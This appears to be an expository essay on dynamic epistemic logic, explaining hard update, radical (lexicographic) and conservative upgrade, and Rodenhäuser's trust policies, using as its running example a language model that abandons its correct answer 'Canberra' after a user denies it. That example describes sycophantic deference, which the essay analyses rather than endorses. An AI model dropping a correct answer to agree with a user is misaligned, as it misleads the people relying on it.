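# Radical (lexicographic) and conservative upgrades as models of a language model's deference to its user

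## What does it mean to describe deference as a reordering of possibilities?

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how knowledge and belief change when information arrives. To model changes of mind, it represents a state of belief as a ranking of possibilities from most to least plausible, and a piece of news as an operation that turns one ranking into another. Radical (or lexicographic) upgrade and conservative upgrade are two such operations. After either one, the agent believes the news, but they preserve different amounts of the old ranking. This makes them candidates for describing deference in language models, where deference means a change of view because the user said something.

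Suppose, as a running example, that someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia. The model considers three cities, which it ranks from most to least plausible as Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. It correctly answers "Canberra". The user replies, "It is not Canberra." The model apologises and answers "Sydney".

Sycophancy is the usual name for a language model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy, and dropping a correct answer after a mild objection is a standard example. Whether a particular retreat is sycophantic depends on how much evidence the user's words carried, not on how the retreat changed the model's ranking. If we ask the model a question, object to its answer and ask again, we learn only which city it ranked first before the objection and which it ranks first now. If all three cities remain possible, three different rankings put Sydney alone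 at the top: Canberra may come second, Melbourne may come second, or the two may tie. If cities can also be ruled out, there are three more.

Three of these six are worth distinguishing here because each results from a well-understood operation. Radical upgrade makes the model prefer every other city to Canberra, so the order becomes Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra. Conservative upgrade promotes only the best city that fits the objection and leaves the rest alone, which gives Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne. Hard update removes Canberra, which leaves Sydney, Melbourne, and no later reordering of those two can bring the old answer back. The user reads "Sydney" in all three cases. A difference appears only when the user asks a further question, such as which city it would be if not Sydney. The model then answers Canberra after a conservative upgrade and Melbourne after either of the other two.

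Radical and conservative upgrade can give different results only when the user's claim leaves more than one possibility open, as "It is not Canberra" does. If the user had said "It is Sydney", only one city would fit the claim, so moving all the fitting cities to the top would be the same as moving the best of them.

### What the ranking contains

A *possible world* is one complete way things might be, as far as the question at hand is concerned. The Canberra world specifies which city is the capital but not the weather there. A *plausibility order* ranks the worlds and allows ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) adds three conditions: the relation "at least as plausible as" is transitive, any two worlds that the agent considers possible are comparable, and every non-empty set of worlds has at least one most plausible member. Comparability means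 that the model must rank Sydney against Melbourne, even if it ranks them equally. The order doesn't record distances between worlds, so Canberra may be slightly or far more plausible than the other cities.

Here, a claim is the set of worlds in which it is true, so the user's *announcement* P is the set containing the worlds Sydney and Melbourne. The other definitions all specify which worlds to inspect.

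The model *believes* whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds. The opening order has only one such world, in which the capital is Canberra, so the model believes this and everything that follows from it, such as that the capital is not Sydney. "Belief" here is a technical term for a feature of the ranking, and using it does not imply that a language model has convictions in the human sense. The logic is also idealised, because its agents believe all the logical consequences of what they believe, which we should not expect of a language model.

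*Conditional belief* is what holds in all the most plausible worlds among those where some supposition Q is true. In symbols, the agent believes P conditional on Q when

max(Q) ⊆ P,

where max(Q) is the set of most plausible Q-worlds. Conditional on "It is not Canberra", the model believes that the capital is Sydney, and this was so before the user objected. Conditional beliefs, as van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, put it, "pre-encode" the beliefs an agent would have on learning something. They also carry information that plain beliefs lack. A model with the order Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney has exactly the same plain beliefs as the one in the example, yet its second choice is different.

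A model *strongly believes* P if it believes P and ranks every world where P is true as more plausible than every world where P is false. The model strongly believes that the capital is not Melbourne, because Canberra and Sydney both rank above Melbourne. It believes, but not strongly, that the capital is not Sydney, because that claim would also be true if the capital were Melbourne, which ranks below Sydney.

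The order also defines two notions of knowledge. *Irrevocable knowledge* is what holds in every world still in the order. Here the only irrevocable knowledge is that the capital is one of the three cities, and this is partly an artefact of the set-up, because leaving Perth out of the order treats "It is not Perth" as something no user could ever dislodge. *Defeasible knowledge*, which van Benthem and Smets call safe belief, is what holds in every world at least as plausible as the actual one. The idea comes from philosophers, including Lehrer and Paxson, who analysed knowledge as true belief that no further truth would undermine.

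With Canberra as the actual capital, the opening order gives the following.

| Claim | Belief | Strong belief | Defeasible knowledge | Irrevocable knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Canberra | yes | yes | yes | no |
| It is not Melbourne | yes | yes | yes | no |
| It is not Sydney | yes | no | yes | no |
| It is one of the three | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Belief and defeasible knowledge coincide in the table only because the top-ranked world is the actual one. If the ranking stayed the same but the capital were Melbourne, "It is not Sydney" would be a true but fragile belief. A user who truthfully said "It is not Canberra" would lead the model to believe that the capital is Sydney, and so to lose its true belief. Van Benthem and Smets give an example with the same structure under the title "Misleading with the truth".

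The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem, due to the logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, that characterizes both kinds of knowledge in terms of conditional belief. An agent irrevocably knows P exactly when it believes P conditional on every claim, and defeasibly knows P exactly when it believes P conditional on every *true* claim. Defeasible knowledge therefore need not survive a false claim, so a model that abandons "Canberra" when a user wrongly denies it may still have defeasibly known the answer beforehand.

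### Supposing something and accepting it

The model may also have replied "Sydney" from a conditional belief, without reordering anything. The encyclopedia distinguishes static from dynamic belief change. In static change, the agent looks up what it believes conditional on the incoming claim and leaves its ranking of possibilities as it was. In dynamic change, the ranking itself changes. Both produce the same immediate answer for a claim about cities, but they differ when the claim is about the agent's own beliefs. For example, "It is Sydney, and you do not believe it" may be true when the user says it, but it becomes false once the model accepts it.

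For a language model, the distinction is between answering "Which city, if not Canberra?" and changing one's mind about Canberra. A model that treats the user's objection as a premise for the rest of the conversation may output "Sydney" without changing how it ranks the possibilities. Describing deference as a reordering therefore assumes that the ranking has changed, which the reply alone does not establish.

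The model can also stop asserting "Canberra" without asserting anything else. Belief revision theorists call the removal of a belief *contraction*, and recent work in this kind of logic covers it too. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) includes a case in which Alice believes that p is false, hears testimony from Bob, and ends up believing neither p nor its negation. In the capital example, the corresponding result would be a tie between Canberra and Sydney, with Melbourne below. A model in that state should express uncertainty. If it is forced to name one city, it may well name Sydney, and an observer would mistake a loss of confidence for a full change of view.

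### Hard and soft information

Whether the old answer survives somewhere in the ranking depends on whether the new information is hard or soft, a distinction that van Benthem (2007) explains with a card game in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*. *Hard information* changes what the agent knows by eliminating worlds. If a player sees the Ace of Spades land on the table, she comes to know that nobody holds it any more. *Soft information* changes the order of the worlds without eliminating any. If she sees an opponent smile, it becomes more likely that he has a trump card, but he may still have none. Radical and conservative upgrade are both responses to soft information.

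Logicians needed soft information because hard information handles mistaken beliefs badly. In the older logic of public announcements, an announcement deletes every world that conflicts with it. Suppose a description of the language model recorded only the worlds compatible with its beliefs, which here means Canberra alone. Deleting Canberra would leave no worlds, and the model would count as believing everything, including contradictions, because any claim is trivially true in all of no worlds. A plausibility order avoids this problem because it also includes the Sydney world, ranked second.

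Van Benthem points out that once an announcement has deleted the worlds on one side of a question, nothing can undo the resulting belief. Announcing not-p after p does not help, because it leaves the hearers with inconsistent knowledge, as *Yet More Modal Logics of Preference Change and Belief Revision* notes.

Applying hard update to a mistaken user also departs from the standard logic, which requires a public announcement to be true. Radical upgrade has no such precondition, as *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (2010) makes explicit. Since the capital is Canberra, "It is not Canberra" could not be a public announcement. Deletion can still represent what a language model does with a false claim if we drop the requirement of truth, but the deleted world is then the actual one. From then on the model "irrevocably knows" something false, so the word "knowledge"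 no longer fits.

Nothing in the sentence "It is not Canberra" marks it as hard or soft. Van Benthem borrows from speech act theory the distinction between what a speaker says and its uptake, the way the recipient reacts, and suggests that the softness may lie in the response rather than the signal. On that reading, the operations can describe deference because recipients can respond to the same words with different operations, depending on how far they trust the user.

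### Where the operations come from

The idea of ranking worlds goes back to David Lewis, who used nested spheres of worlds in 1973 to say when a counterfactual is true. Roughly, it is true when its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent does. Belief revision theory began with sentences instead. In the theory that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, known as AGM, a belief state is a logically closed set of sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, and a list of postulates governs how the set may change. Adam Grove connected the two approaches in 1988 by treating Lewis-style spheres as levels of plausibility, with the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs at the centre. In the same year, Wolfgang Spohn numbered the levels so that beliefs could have degrees. AGM's postulates constrain what an agent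 believes after one revision, but not its new conditional beliefs, on which the next revision depends. A ranking of worlds supplies those conditional beliefs. In the 1990s, Craig Boutilier proposed the conservative policy for updating the ranking, and Abhaya Nayak developed the lexicographic one.

Van Benthem's 2007 paper brought both policies into dynamic epistemic logic and gave each a complete set of axioms. Baltag and Smets describe his work as the "trigger" for their own. Their paper *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (2008) presents a single update rule that can simulate many revision policies. Van Benthem mentions a survey by Hans Rott that contains 27 such policies. More recently, *Iterated belief revision* (2025) compares lexicographic, natural (that is, conservative) and several other revisions by the belief states each can produce, for instance whether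 it can make two claims equally believed or turn a belief into a dogma.

AGM's Success postulate requires an agent to believe whatever it has just learned, and van Benthem and Smets remark that a single new input can therefore override long experience to the contrary. Radical and conservative upgrade satisfy the postulate for plain factual claims that the agent considers possible, such as the one in the Canberra example. They can describe how a model defers to its user, but they don't explain why it defers when it could have kept its answer of "Canberra".

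## How do the upgrades work, and are "radical" and "lexicographic" the same?

In dynamic epistemic logic, "radical upgrade" and "lexicographic upgrade" name the same operation, but in the literature on belief revision, "radical revision" usually names a different one, which is much closer to hard update. Someone who reports that a language model "radically revised" its answer of "Canberra" may therefore mean either that Canberra dropped to the bottom of the ranking or that it was removed from the ranking.

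### Three ways to accept a claim

P is the set of worlds in which the user's claim is true. x ≽ y means that world x is at least as plausible as world y, and x ≽′ y means that this holds after the upgrade. Much of the literature reverses the order, so that the smallest worlds are the most plausible, and therefore uses "min" where the definitions below use "max".

*Hard update*, !P, deletes every world outside P. Among the worlds that remain, x ≽′ y exactly when x ≽ y.

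*Radical upgrade*, ⇑P, keeps every world and puts those in P above the others. Here x ≽′ y exactly when

- x is in P and y is not, or
- x and y are both in P or both outside it, and x ≽ y.

*Conservative upgrade*, ↑P, also keeps every world but promotes only max(P), the most plausible worlds in P. Here x ≽′ y exactly when

- x is in max(P), or
- neither x nor y is in max(P), and x ≽ y.

*On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) states both upgrades in this pairwise form. Van Benthem compares radical upgrade to a social revolution, in which an underclass becomes the upper class, and conservative upgrade to co-opting the underclass's leaders while leaving the rest of society unchanged. Rodenhäuser (2014), in *A Matter of Trust*, treats such operations as degrees of trust in a source, but the definitions specify only which worlds move.

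For the claim "It is not Canberra", P contains Sydney and Melbourne, and max(P) contains only Sydney. The table shows the higher-ranked city in each pair.

| Pair | Before | After !P | After ⇑P | After ↑P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney and Melbourne | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Canberra and Sydney | Canberra | only Sydney is left | Sydney | Sydney |
| Canberra and Melbourne | Canberra | only Melbourne is left | Melbourne | Canberra |
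| Whole order | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | Sydney, Melbourne | Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne |

The two upgrades differ only in how they rank Canberra and Melbourne. Radical upgrade puts Melbourne higher because Melbourne fits the claim and Canberra does not. Conservative upgrade keeps their existing order because neither is the best city that fits.

The two upgrades also treat ties differently. Suppose we add Perth to the order, tied with Melbourne at the bottom, and the user says "It is Sydney or Melbourne". Radical upgrade gives Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Perth, breaking the tie in favour of the city the user mentioned. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) has a four-world example with the same structure. Conservative upgrade gives Sydney, then Canberra, then Melbourne and Perth, still tied. Because conservative upgrade can leave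 such ties in place, *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* excludes it from the class of operations it calls admissible, which must put a P-world strictly above any non-P-world that was no more plausible beforehand.

Neither upgrade can create a tie. *Iterated belief revision* proves this by showing that every level of the new order lies inside some level of the old one. If a model ranked Canberra above Sydney but is undecided between them after the user objects, it has performed neither upgrade.

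Conservative upgrade is a special case of radical upgrade. Pacuit (2011) points out in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 13* that a conservative upgrade with P (↑P) has the same effect as a radical upgrade with the narrower claim that the actual world is one of the best P-worlds. In the example, a conservative upgrade with "It is not Canberra" gives the same order as a radical upgrade with "It is Sydney". So even if we knew a language model's full ranking before and after the objection, we might not be able to tell whether it had accepted the user's claim conservatively or had taken the user to mean Sydney and accepted that radically.

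A claim may also be false in every world in the order. If the order contains only worlds for the three cities and the user says "It is Perth", hard update deletes every world. Both upgrades leave the order unchanged, so the model does not come to believe the claim.

If the model already believes the claim, conservative upgrade changes nothing, because the best P-worlds are already at the top. Radical upgrade may still change the order, so a user can change the model's second choice while agreeing with its first. Suppose the user, instead of objecting, says "Right, it is not Sydney". The model already believes this, but a radical upgrade moves Melbourne above Sydney, making the order Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney.

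### What the names refer to

A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter, then by the next letter if the first ones match. Radical upgrade likewise ranks worlds first by whether they fit the claim, and uses the old order only to break ties.

Van Benthem calls ⇑P "lexicographic upgrade" and ↑P "elite change" or, later in the same paper, "conservative upgrade". *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* and Pacuit define the same ⇑P under the name "radical upgrade", and Baltag and Smets also treat radical and lexicographic upgrade as one operation.

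The belief revision literature divides up the words differently. Rott (2009), in *Shifting Priorities*, catalogues twenty-seven ways of changing beliefs. He calls the lexicographic policy "moderate revision" and gives the name "radical revision" to an operation that the logician Krister Segerberg had called irrevocable. After a radical revision by P, the agent treats every world outside P as inaccessible. Rott characterizes the operation by the equation

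(K ∗ P) ∗ Q = K ∗ (P ∧ Q),

where K is the agent's set of beliefs, ∗ stands for revision, and the agent considers each new claim possible when it arrives. Revising by P and then by Q therefore has the same result as revising once by both together, so the agent never gives P up. Van Benthem has a matching law for hard updates with plain facts, on which announcing A and then B has the same effect as announcing "A and B". Rott's radical revision thus does to the ranking what hard update does, without the requirement that P be true. Applied to "It is not Canberra", it leaves Sydney and Melbourne.

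*Iterated belief revision* also distinguishes radical from lexicographic revision, but keeps the excluded worlds in a bottom class that stands for the impossible. If that class already contains all the cities the model has ruled out, the claim "It is not Canberra" adds Canberra to it. The paper, like Rott, also has an operator called *very radical revision*, which keeps the P-worlds in their old order and ties all the other worlds below them, where a later claim can still move them back up. With three cities and the claim "It is not Canberra", very radical revision gives the same order as radical upgrade, because Canberra is the only world outside P. In the example with Perth, it leaves Canberra and Perth tied at the bottom, whereas radical upgrade keeps Canberra ahead.

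| Effect on the ranking | Dynamic epistemic logic | Rott | *Iterated belief revision* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All P-worlds move above the rest | radical or lexicographic upgrade | moderate revision | lexicographic revision |
| Only the best P-worlds move to the top | conservative upgrade | conservative revision | natural revision |
| Worlds outside P become impossible | hard update | radical revision | radical revision |
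| Worlds outside P end up tied below P | – | very radical revision | very radical revision |

The words "upgrade" and "revision" don't reliably identify the operation either. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, follows dynamic epistemic logic and calls the lexicographic operation "radical belief revision". Rott (2007), in *Bounded Revision*, studies a range of operations with conservative revision at one end and "moderate" revision at the other, and admits that "moderate" is an odd name for an extreme.

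### Why all three give the same answer

After a single claim P, all three operations give the model the same beliefs about the capital, provided that P is true in at least one world of the order. This is because each operation puts max(P), the P-worlds that ranked highest before the claim, at the top of the new order.

Hard update keeps only the P-worlds, in their old order, so the best remaining worlds are those in max(P). Radical upgrade ranks every P-world above every other world and keeps the P-worlds in their old order, so max(P) is again at the top. Conservative upgrade puts max(P) at the top by definition.

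The model believes whatever holds in all the top worlds. After any of the operations, it therefore believes R exactly when

max(P) ⊆ R,

which is the condition under which it already believed R given P. All the new beliefs about the capital were conditional beliefs beforehand. Rott makes the corresponding observation about the methods of iterated revision in his catalogue, which essentially agree on what the agent believes after one step. They differ in the state that the agent is left in, and so in how it will respond to the next claim.

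The two upgrades can still differ in what the agent believes about its own conditional beliefs. "If it were not Sydney, you would say Melbourne" is true of the model after a radical upgrade and false after a conservative one, although both put Sydney at the top.

Accepting the same false claim can also make a model lose more knowledge under one upgrade than under the other, even when its answer is the same. Before the objection, the model defeasibly knew that the capital was not Melbourne, because this held in every world at least as plausible as the actual one, Canberra. After a conservative upgrade only Sydney ranks above Canberra, so the model still knows this. After a radical upgrade both other cities rank above Canberra, and the model defeasibly knows only that the capital is one of the three. *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* gives the general law.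 If P is false, an agent defeasibly knows R after a radical upgrade with P only if R holds in every P-world that the agent considers possible and in every non-P-world at least as plausible as the actual one.

### Claims that single out one world

Radical and conservative upgrade coincide when the user says "It is Sydney", because max(P) = P whenever P contains a single world. Both give the order Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne. Hard update differs because it leaves only Sydney.

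*Iterated belief revision* proves the slightly more general result that the two upgrades coincide whenever all the P-worlds are tied. They also coincide when the model already strongly believes P, since neither changes anything. In all other cases they differ, because some P-world outside max(P) has a non-P-world level with it or above it. Radical upgrade moves that P-world above the non-P-world, but conservative upgrade does not.

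This limits what we can learn from a user who proposes a specific wrong answer. But whether such a claim picks out a single world depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose the model ranks three possibilities, from most to least plausible: Canberra; Sydney, after a recent move of the capital; and Sydney all along. The user says "It is Sydney". Both upgrades put the recent move at the top, but conservative upgrade leaves Canberra second, while radical upgrade puts "Sydney all along" second. If the model then learns that the capital has not moved recently, it returns to "Canberra" after a conservative upgrade and stays with "Sydney" after a radical one. So the two upgrades are certain to coincide only if the model ranks all the ways the user's answer could be right as equally plausible.

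### The reduction laws

The operations differ in their effects on conditional beliefs. We can work out these effects with van Benthem's *reduction axioms*, one for each operation, which express the agent's conditional beliefs after the change in terms of its beliefs before it. The axioms are simplest when all the claims are factual, meaning that none is about what the agent knows or believes.

Write B(R | Q) for "the agent believes R given Q", E(Q) for "Q is true in some world of the order", and [⇑P] for "after a radical upgrade with P". The law for radical upgrade is

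[⇑P] B(R | Q) ↔ (E(P ∧ Q) ∧ B(R | P ∧ Q)) ∨ (¬E(P ∧ Q) ∧ B(R | Q)).

If P and Q can be true together, the new belief given Q is the old belief given both P and Q. Otherwise, it is the old belief given Q alone.

This holds because the upgrade ranks any Q-worlds that are also P-worlds above all the other Q-worlds and keeps their order among themselves. The best Q-worlds are then the worlds that ranked best before the upgrade among those where both P and Q are true. If no Q-world is a P-world, the upgrade doesn't change the order among the Q-worlds.

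The law for conservative upgrade has a stricter condition:

[↑P] B(R | Q) ↔ (¬B(¬Q | P) ∧ B(R | P ∧ Q)) ∨ (B(¬Q | P) ∧ B(R | Q)).

Here ¬B(¬Q | P) means that Q is true in at least one of the best P-worlds. Only then does P affect what the agent believes given Q. (The printed version of this axiom in van Benthem's paper has a misplaced bracket, and Pacuit gives it correctly.)

Van Benthem leaves the proof to the reader, but it is short. The upgrade moves the worlds in max(P) to the top of the order. If any of them are Q-worlds, those are now the best Q-worlds. They were also the best worlds where P and Q are both true before the upgrade, because every other such world ranked below them. If none of them are Q-worlds, no Q-world has moved, so the best Q-worlds are the same as before.

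For hard update there is no fallback:

[!P] B(R | Q) ↔ (P → B(R | P ∧ Q)).

The P in front of the arrow expresses the requirement that an announcement be true. Without that requirement, the law is that the new belief given Q is the old belief given P and Q.

In the example, let P be the user's claim, "It is not Canberra", and let Q be the supposition in the user's question, "It is not Sydney". Both are true in the Melbourne world, so after a radical upgrade the model gives its old answer given both P and Q, which is Melbourne. The best P-world was Sydney, where Q is false, so after a conservative upgrade the model gives its old answer given Q alone, which is Canberra. The two upgrades can give different answers only if the supposition is compatible with the user's claim but excludes all the best worlds in which that claim is true.

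Rott's rules for conservative and moderate revision in belief revision theory follow the same pattern. Under both, revising by P and then by Q gives the same result as revising once, either by "P and Q" or by Q alone. The conditions for using "P and Q" match van Benthem's. Conservative revision uses it if Q is consistent with what the agent believes after accepting P, and moderate revision uses it as long as P and Q are jointly possible.

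Rott also proves that every rule of this form satisfies the postulates of Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, provided that its condition guarantees that P and Q are jointly possible. These postulates require that the order among the P-worlds and the order among the other worlds stay the same, and that no world outside P move up relative to a world inside it. Both upgrades satisfy the postulates, but Rott's radical revision does not, so he leaves it out of *Bounded Revision*.

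### From the laws to a complete logic

A logic is *complete* if its axioms and rules are enough to derive every formula that is true in all models. Van Benthem proves completeness for each of his operations by showing how to eliminate the operation from any formula.

The law for conditional belief is one of four kinds that he needs. The others are simpler. An upgrade doesn't change which city is the capital, so for any atomic fact q,

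[⇑P] q ↔ q.

An upgrade has exactly one result, so "not R" holds after it exactly when R does not hold after it. "R and S" holds after an upgrade exactly when R and S both hold after it.

Each law moves the upgrade one step further into a formula, until it stands directly in front of an atomic fact and disappears. Take the statement that after a radical upgrade with "It is not Canberra", the model no longer believes that the capital is Canberra. With c for "It is Canberra", this is

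[⇑¬c] ¬B(c).

The law for negation turns it into ¬[⇑¬c] B(c). Plain belief is belief given something trivially true, so the law for conditional belief then gives

¬((E(¬c) ∧ B(c | ¬c)) ∨ (¬E(¬c) ∧ B(c))).

The formula no longer contains an upgrade, so we can check it against the initial order. There is a world where Canberra is not the capital, and in the best such world the capital is Sydney, so neither half of the disjunction is true and the statement holds.

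Suppose a formula containing upgrades is true in all models. The laws convert it into an equivalent formula without upgrades, which is therefore also true in all models. The underlying logic of conditional belief is complete, so we can derive the converted formula there, then apply the laws in reverse to derive the original. The same conversion gives a mechanical test for validity, as long as the underlying logic has one.

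The conversion would fail if the language could express only plain belief. An agent's beliefs after an upgrade depend on its earlier conditional beliefs, so the law for plain belief refers to conditional beliefs, and a second upgrade requires a law for how those change. Van Benthem concludes that AGM would also need postulates for acquiring conditional beliefs to cover repeated change.

The laws need adjusting for claims about the agent's own beliefs, because the upgrade can change whether such claims are true. The full versions replace Q with [⇑P] Q, which means that Q will be true after the upgrade, and R with [⇑P] R. For facts about capitals, Q is equivalent to [⇑P] Q and R to [⇑P] R, so the simple versions suffice.

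Van Benthem summarises the result in the slogan that the epistemic present already contains the epistemic future. If a language model's deference were a radical upgrade, its conditional answers before the objection would determine all its answers afterwards. The same would be true of a conservative upgrade, with a different law. Completeness concerns only whether the axioms capture the operation, so it gives no reason to think that a language model follows either law.

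The method has limits even as logic. Eliminating the operations can make a formula exponentially longer. Van Benthem also notes that real conversation includes instructions such as repeating an assertion until it has the intended effect, "as in flattery or threats". He reports that, for hard updates, adding such instructions to the language makes the logic undecidable and impossible to axiomatize.

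## How do the operators express how far a source is trusted?

An upgrade describes a single change of mind, whereas trust in a source covers how one would react to anything it might say. Rodenhäuser connects the two by treating a degree of trust in a source as a fixed policy for changing one's ranking whenever that source makes a claim. He calls such a policy a *dynamic attitude*. Performing a radical upgrade on everything the user says is one dynamic attitude, and always performing a conservative upgrade is another. Rodenhäuser published an earlier version of the theory with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets in 2012.

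The examples in this literature are doctors, stockbrokers and weather forecasts rather than users of language models, so applying the operators to a user's claim about the capital of Australia is an extrapolation.

### Trust as a policy

Rodenhäuser borrows an example from Wolfgang Spohn, in which you learn that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle. You might read it in a sensationalist tabloid, a serious newspaper, or an official announcement by the Brazilian government. You might watch a television documentary, read an article by a famous zoologist in *Nature*, or travel to the jungle and see the tigers. You receive the same information in all six cases, but with increasing certainty.

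Rodenhäuser attributes the difference to your attitude towards the source, not to the content. Seeing the tigers yourself may call for infallible trust, his name for hard update. The article in *Nature* could call for strong trust (radical upgrade), because you might still want to go and check. He suggests minimal trust (conservative upgrade) for the documentary and the government announcement.

This notion of trust is narrow, covering only the information a source provides and not, for example, whether a friend will help in an emergency. It also does not depend on why the receiver reacts as it does. A language model that performed a radical upgrade on every claim by its user would count as strongly trusting the user, whether because users are usually right or because its training had rewarded agreement.

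Rodenhäuser counts a way of transforming a ranking as a dynamic attitude only if hearing a claim twice in a row has the same effect as hearing it once, and worlds the hearer has already ruled out make no difference. A contradictory claim contains no usable information, so it must either leave the ranking unchanged or empty it. Every dynamic attitude must also have an opposite, which transforms the ranking for P as the original does for not-P.

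The operators treat a claim as a set of possible worlds, so two wordings of the same claim must have the same effect. If a language model keeps its answer of Canberra when the user says "It is not Canberra" but drops it when the user says "Canberra is not the capital", no dynamic attitude describes how it treats that user.

### Comparing policies

Rodenhäuser compares policies by asking when a claim would be redundant. After seeing the tigers, you learn nothing new from the tabloid about whether they exist, but you would still learn something from seeing them if you had read only the tabloid.

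The *fixed point* of a policy is the state in which hearing P from the source changes nothing. The fixed point of hard update is irrevocable knowledge of P, because only then are there no worlds left to delete. For radical upgrade it is strong belief in P, and for conservative upgrade it is belief in P. (Both upgrades also change nothing if the order contains no P-worlds at all, so strictly speaking their fixed points include that case.)

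A state is a fixed point of a policy only if the policy always produces it and has no further effect once the agent is in it. Hard update always produces belief in P, but belief is not its fixed point. An agent can believe P while its order still contains worlds outside P, and a hard update would delete them.

One policy *subsumes* another if applying the second after the first, with the same claim, changes nothing. Radical upgrade subsumes conservative upgrade because it puts the best P-worlds at the top. Conservative upgrade does not subsume radical upgrade. For example, after a conservative upgrade with "It is not Canberra", the order is Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, and a radical upgrade with the same claim would still move Melbourne above Canberra.

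Rodenhäuser proves that one policy subsumes another exactly when its fixed point entails the other's, as strong belief entails belief. After the agent follows the first policy, hearing the claim again would change nothing, so the agent is in that policy's fixed point. If this fixed point entails the second policy's, following the second policy changes nothing, so the first subsumes the second. Conversely, suppose the first policy subsumes the second and the agent is already in the first fixed point. Following the first policy then changes nothing, so by subsumption following the second changes nothing either, and the agent is also in the second fixed point.

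### The seven degrees

Seven policies form a line in which each subsumes the next. The table again uses the order with Perth (Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne = Perth) and the claim "It is Sydney or Melbourne". An equals sign marks a tie.

| Degree of trust | Reaction to P | State it produces if P is possible | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible (hard update) | delete every world outside P | irrevocable knowledge of P | Sydney, Melbourne |
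| Strong (radical upgrade) | put all P-worlds above the rest | strong belief in P | Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Perth |
| Moderate (restrained upgrade) | break ties in favour of P, then promote the best P-worlds | refined belief: belief in P, with no ties between P-worlds and others | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth |
| Minimal (conservative upgrade) | promote the best P-worlds | belief in P | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne = Perth |
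| Semi-trust | add the best P-worlds to the top worlds | P is plausible: it holds in at least one top world | Canberra = Sydney, Melbourne = Perth |
| Weak semi-trust | make the best P-worlds at least as good as the worst other worlds | P is remotely plausible: the other worlds do not all rank above the P-worlds | unchanged |
| Bare semi-trust | check that there are P-worlds | P is possible | unchanged |

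The first four degrees make the agent believe P, and the other three do not. Bare semi-trust leaves the order unchanged if P is possible and empties it otherwise. It represents a source that the agent learns nothing from but that never contradicts what the agent knows.

Strong, moderate and minimal trust all lead the model in the table to believe "It is Sydney or Melbourne", but they differ in how easily further information overturns that belief. If the model then learns for certain that the capital is not Sydney, it keeps the belief only after strong trust, because only strong trust ranks Melbourne above Canberra. If the model learns instead that the capital is Melbourne or Perth, it also keeps the belief after moderate trust, which broke the tie between those two cities in Melbourne's favour. After minimal trust, the model is undecided between Melbourne and Perth.

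In general, a strong belief in P survives any hard information compatible with P. A refined belief survives if P is true in at least one of the best worlds that fit the information. A plain belief can be lost in either case.

Minimal trust is the weakest policy that makes the agent believe every claim from the source that it considers possible. Any other policy that does this subsumes it, because once the agent believes P, a conservative upgrade with P changes nothing. So if a language model always comes to believe what its user says, unless it has already ruled the claim out, its trust in the user is at least minimal.

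The fixed point doesn't determine the policy. A policy that leaves an agent's order unchanged if the agent irrevocably knows P, and otherwise empties it, has the same fixed point as hard update, but it is hardly a way of learning anything. To choose between policies with the same fixed point, Rodenhäuser also requires the policy to change the order as little as possible.

### Semi-trust and suspended judgement

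Semi-trust is appropriate for a source that is trying to help but may not be competent. Rodenhäuser's example is a weather forecast. You expect fine weather tomorrow, but the forecast predicts heavy rain. You stop believing the weather will be fine, but you don't start believing it will rain, and perhaps you take an umbrella just in case.

Suppose a language model semi-trusts its user and initially ranks Canberra as the most plausible capital, followed by Sydney and then Melbourne. When the user says "It is Sydney", the model raises Sydney to tie with Canberra. It now suspends judgement between the two cities but still believes that the capital is not Melbourne. Neither radical nor conservative upgrade could produce this result, because they never create ties.

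Contraction, the removal of a belief, can produce the same tie. Rodenhäuser makes the general connection through the opposite policy, *semi-distrust*, under which hearing P casts doubt on P. He cites it as a typical example of an operation that satisfies the AGM postulates for contraction.

Semi-trust and weak semi-trust differ when the user proposes the model's last choice. If the user says "It is Melbourne", a model with semi-trust ranks Melbourne level with Canberra and above Sydney. A model with weak semi-trust raises Melbourne only to the level of Sydney, the lowest-ranked of the other cities. It still answers "Canberra", but Melbourne and Sydney now tie for second, so a model can defer somewhat to its user without changing its answer.

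An agent may need semi-trust to reach a state of doubt. Suppose the order contains only two worlds, Canberra and Sydney, with Canberra on top, and every policy available to the agent makes it believe whatever it considers possible. A claim that is true in both worlds changes nothing, and one that is true in neither changes nothing or empties the order. A claim that is true in only one world must put that world strictly on top, so the two worlds never tie, however many claims the agent hears.

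Rodenhäuser concludes that no set of such policies lets an agent reach every possible ranking of its remaining worlds. So if a language model considers only two cities and either accepts or ignores each of the user's claims, the user can make it switch answers but not make it undecided. Hard update, conservative upgrade and semi-trust together do allow every ranking. The agent can first delete the worlds it doesn't need by hard update, then use semi-trust to make the others equally plausible, and finally build the desired order from the bottom up by conservative upgrades.

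### Ignoring and distrusting the user

*Neutrality* is the policy of ignoring a source. In Rodenhäuser's example, Bart tells Jessica that he is the man of her dreams, and she dismisses it. She may think differently of Bart for saying it, but her opinion on the matter stays the same. Every other policy subsumes neutrality, because neutrality never changes the order. *Isolation*, at the other extreme, empties the order whatever the source says. Rodenhäuser uses it to represent a blocked channel, through which the agent cannot receive any information.

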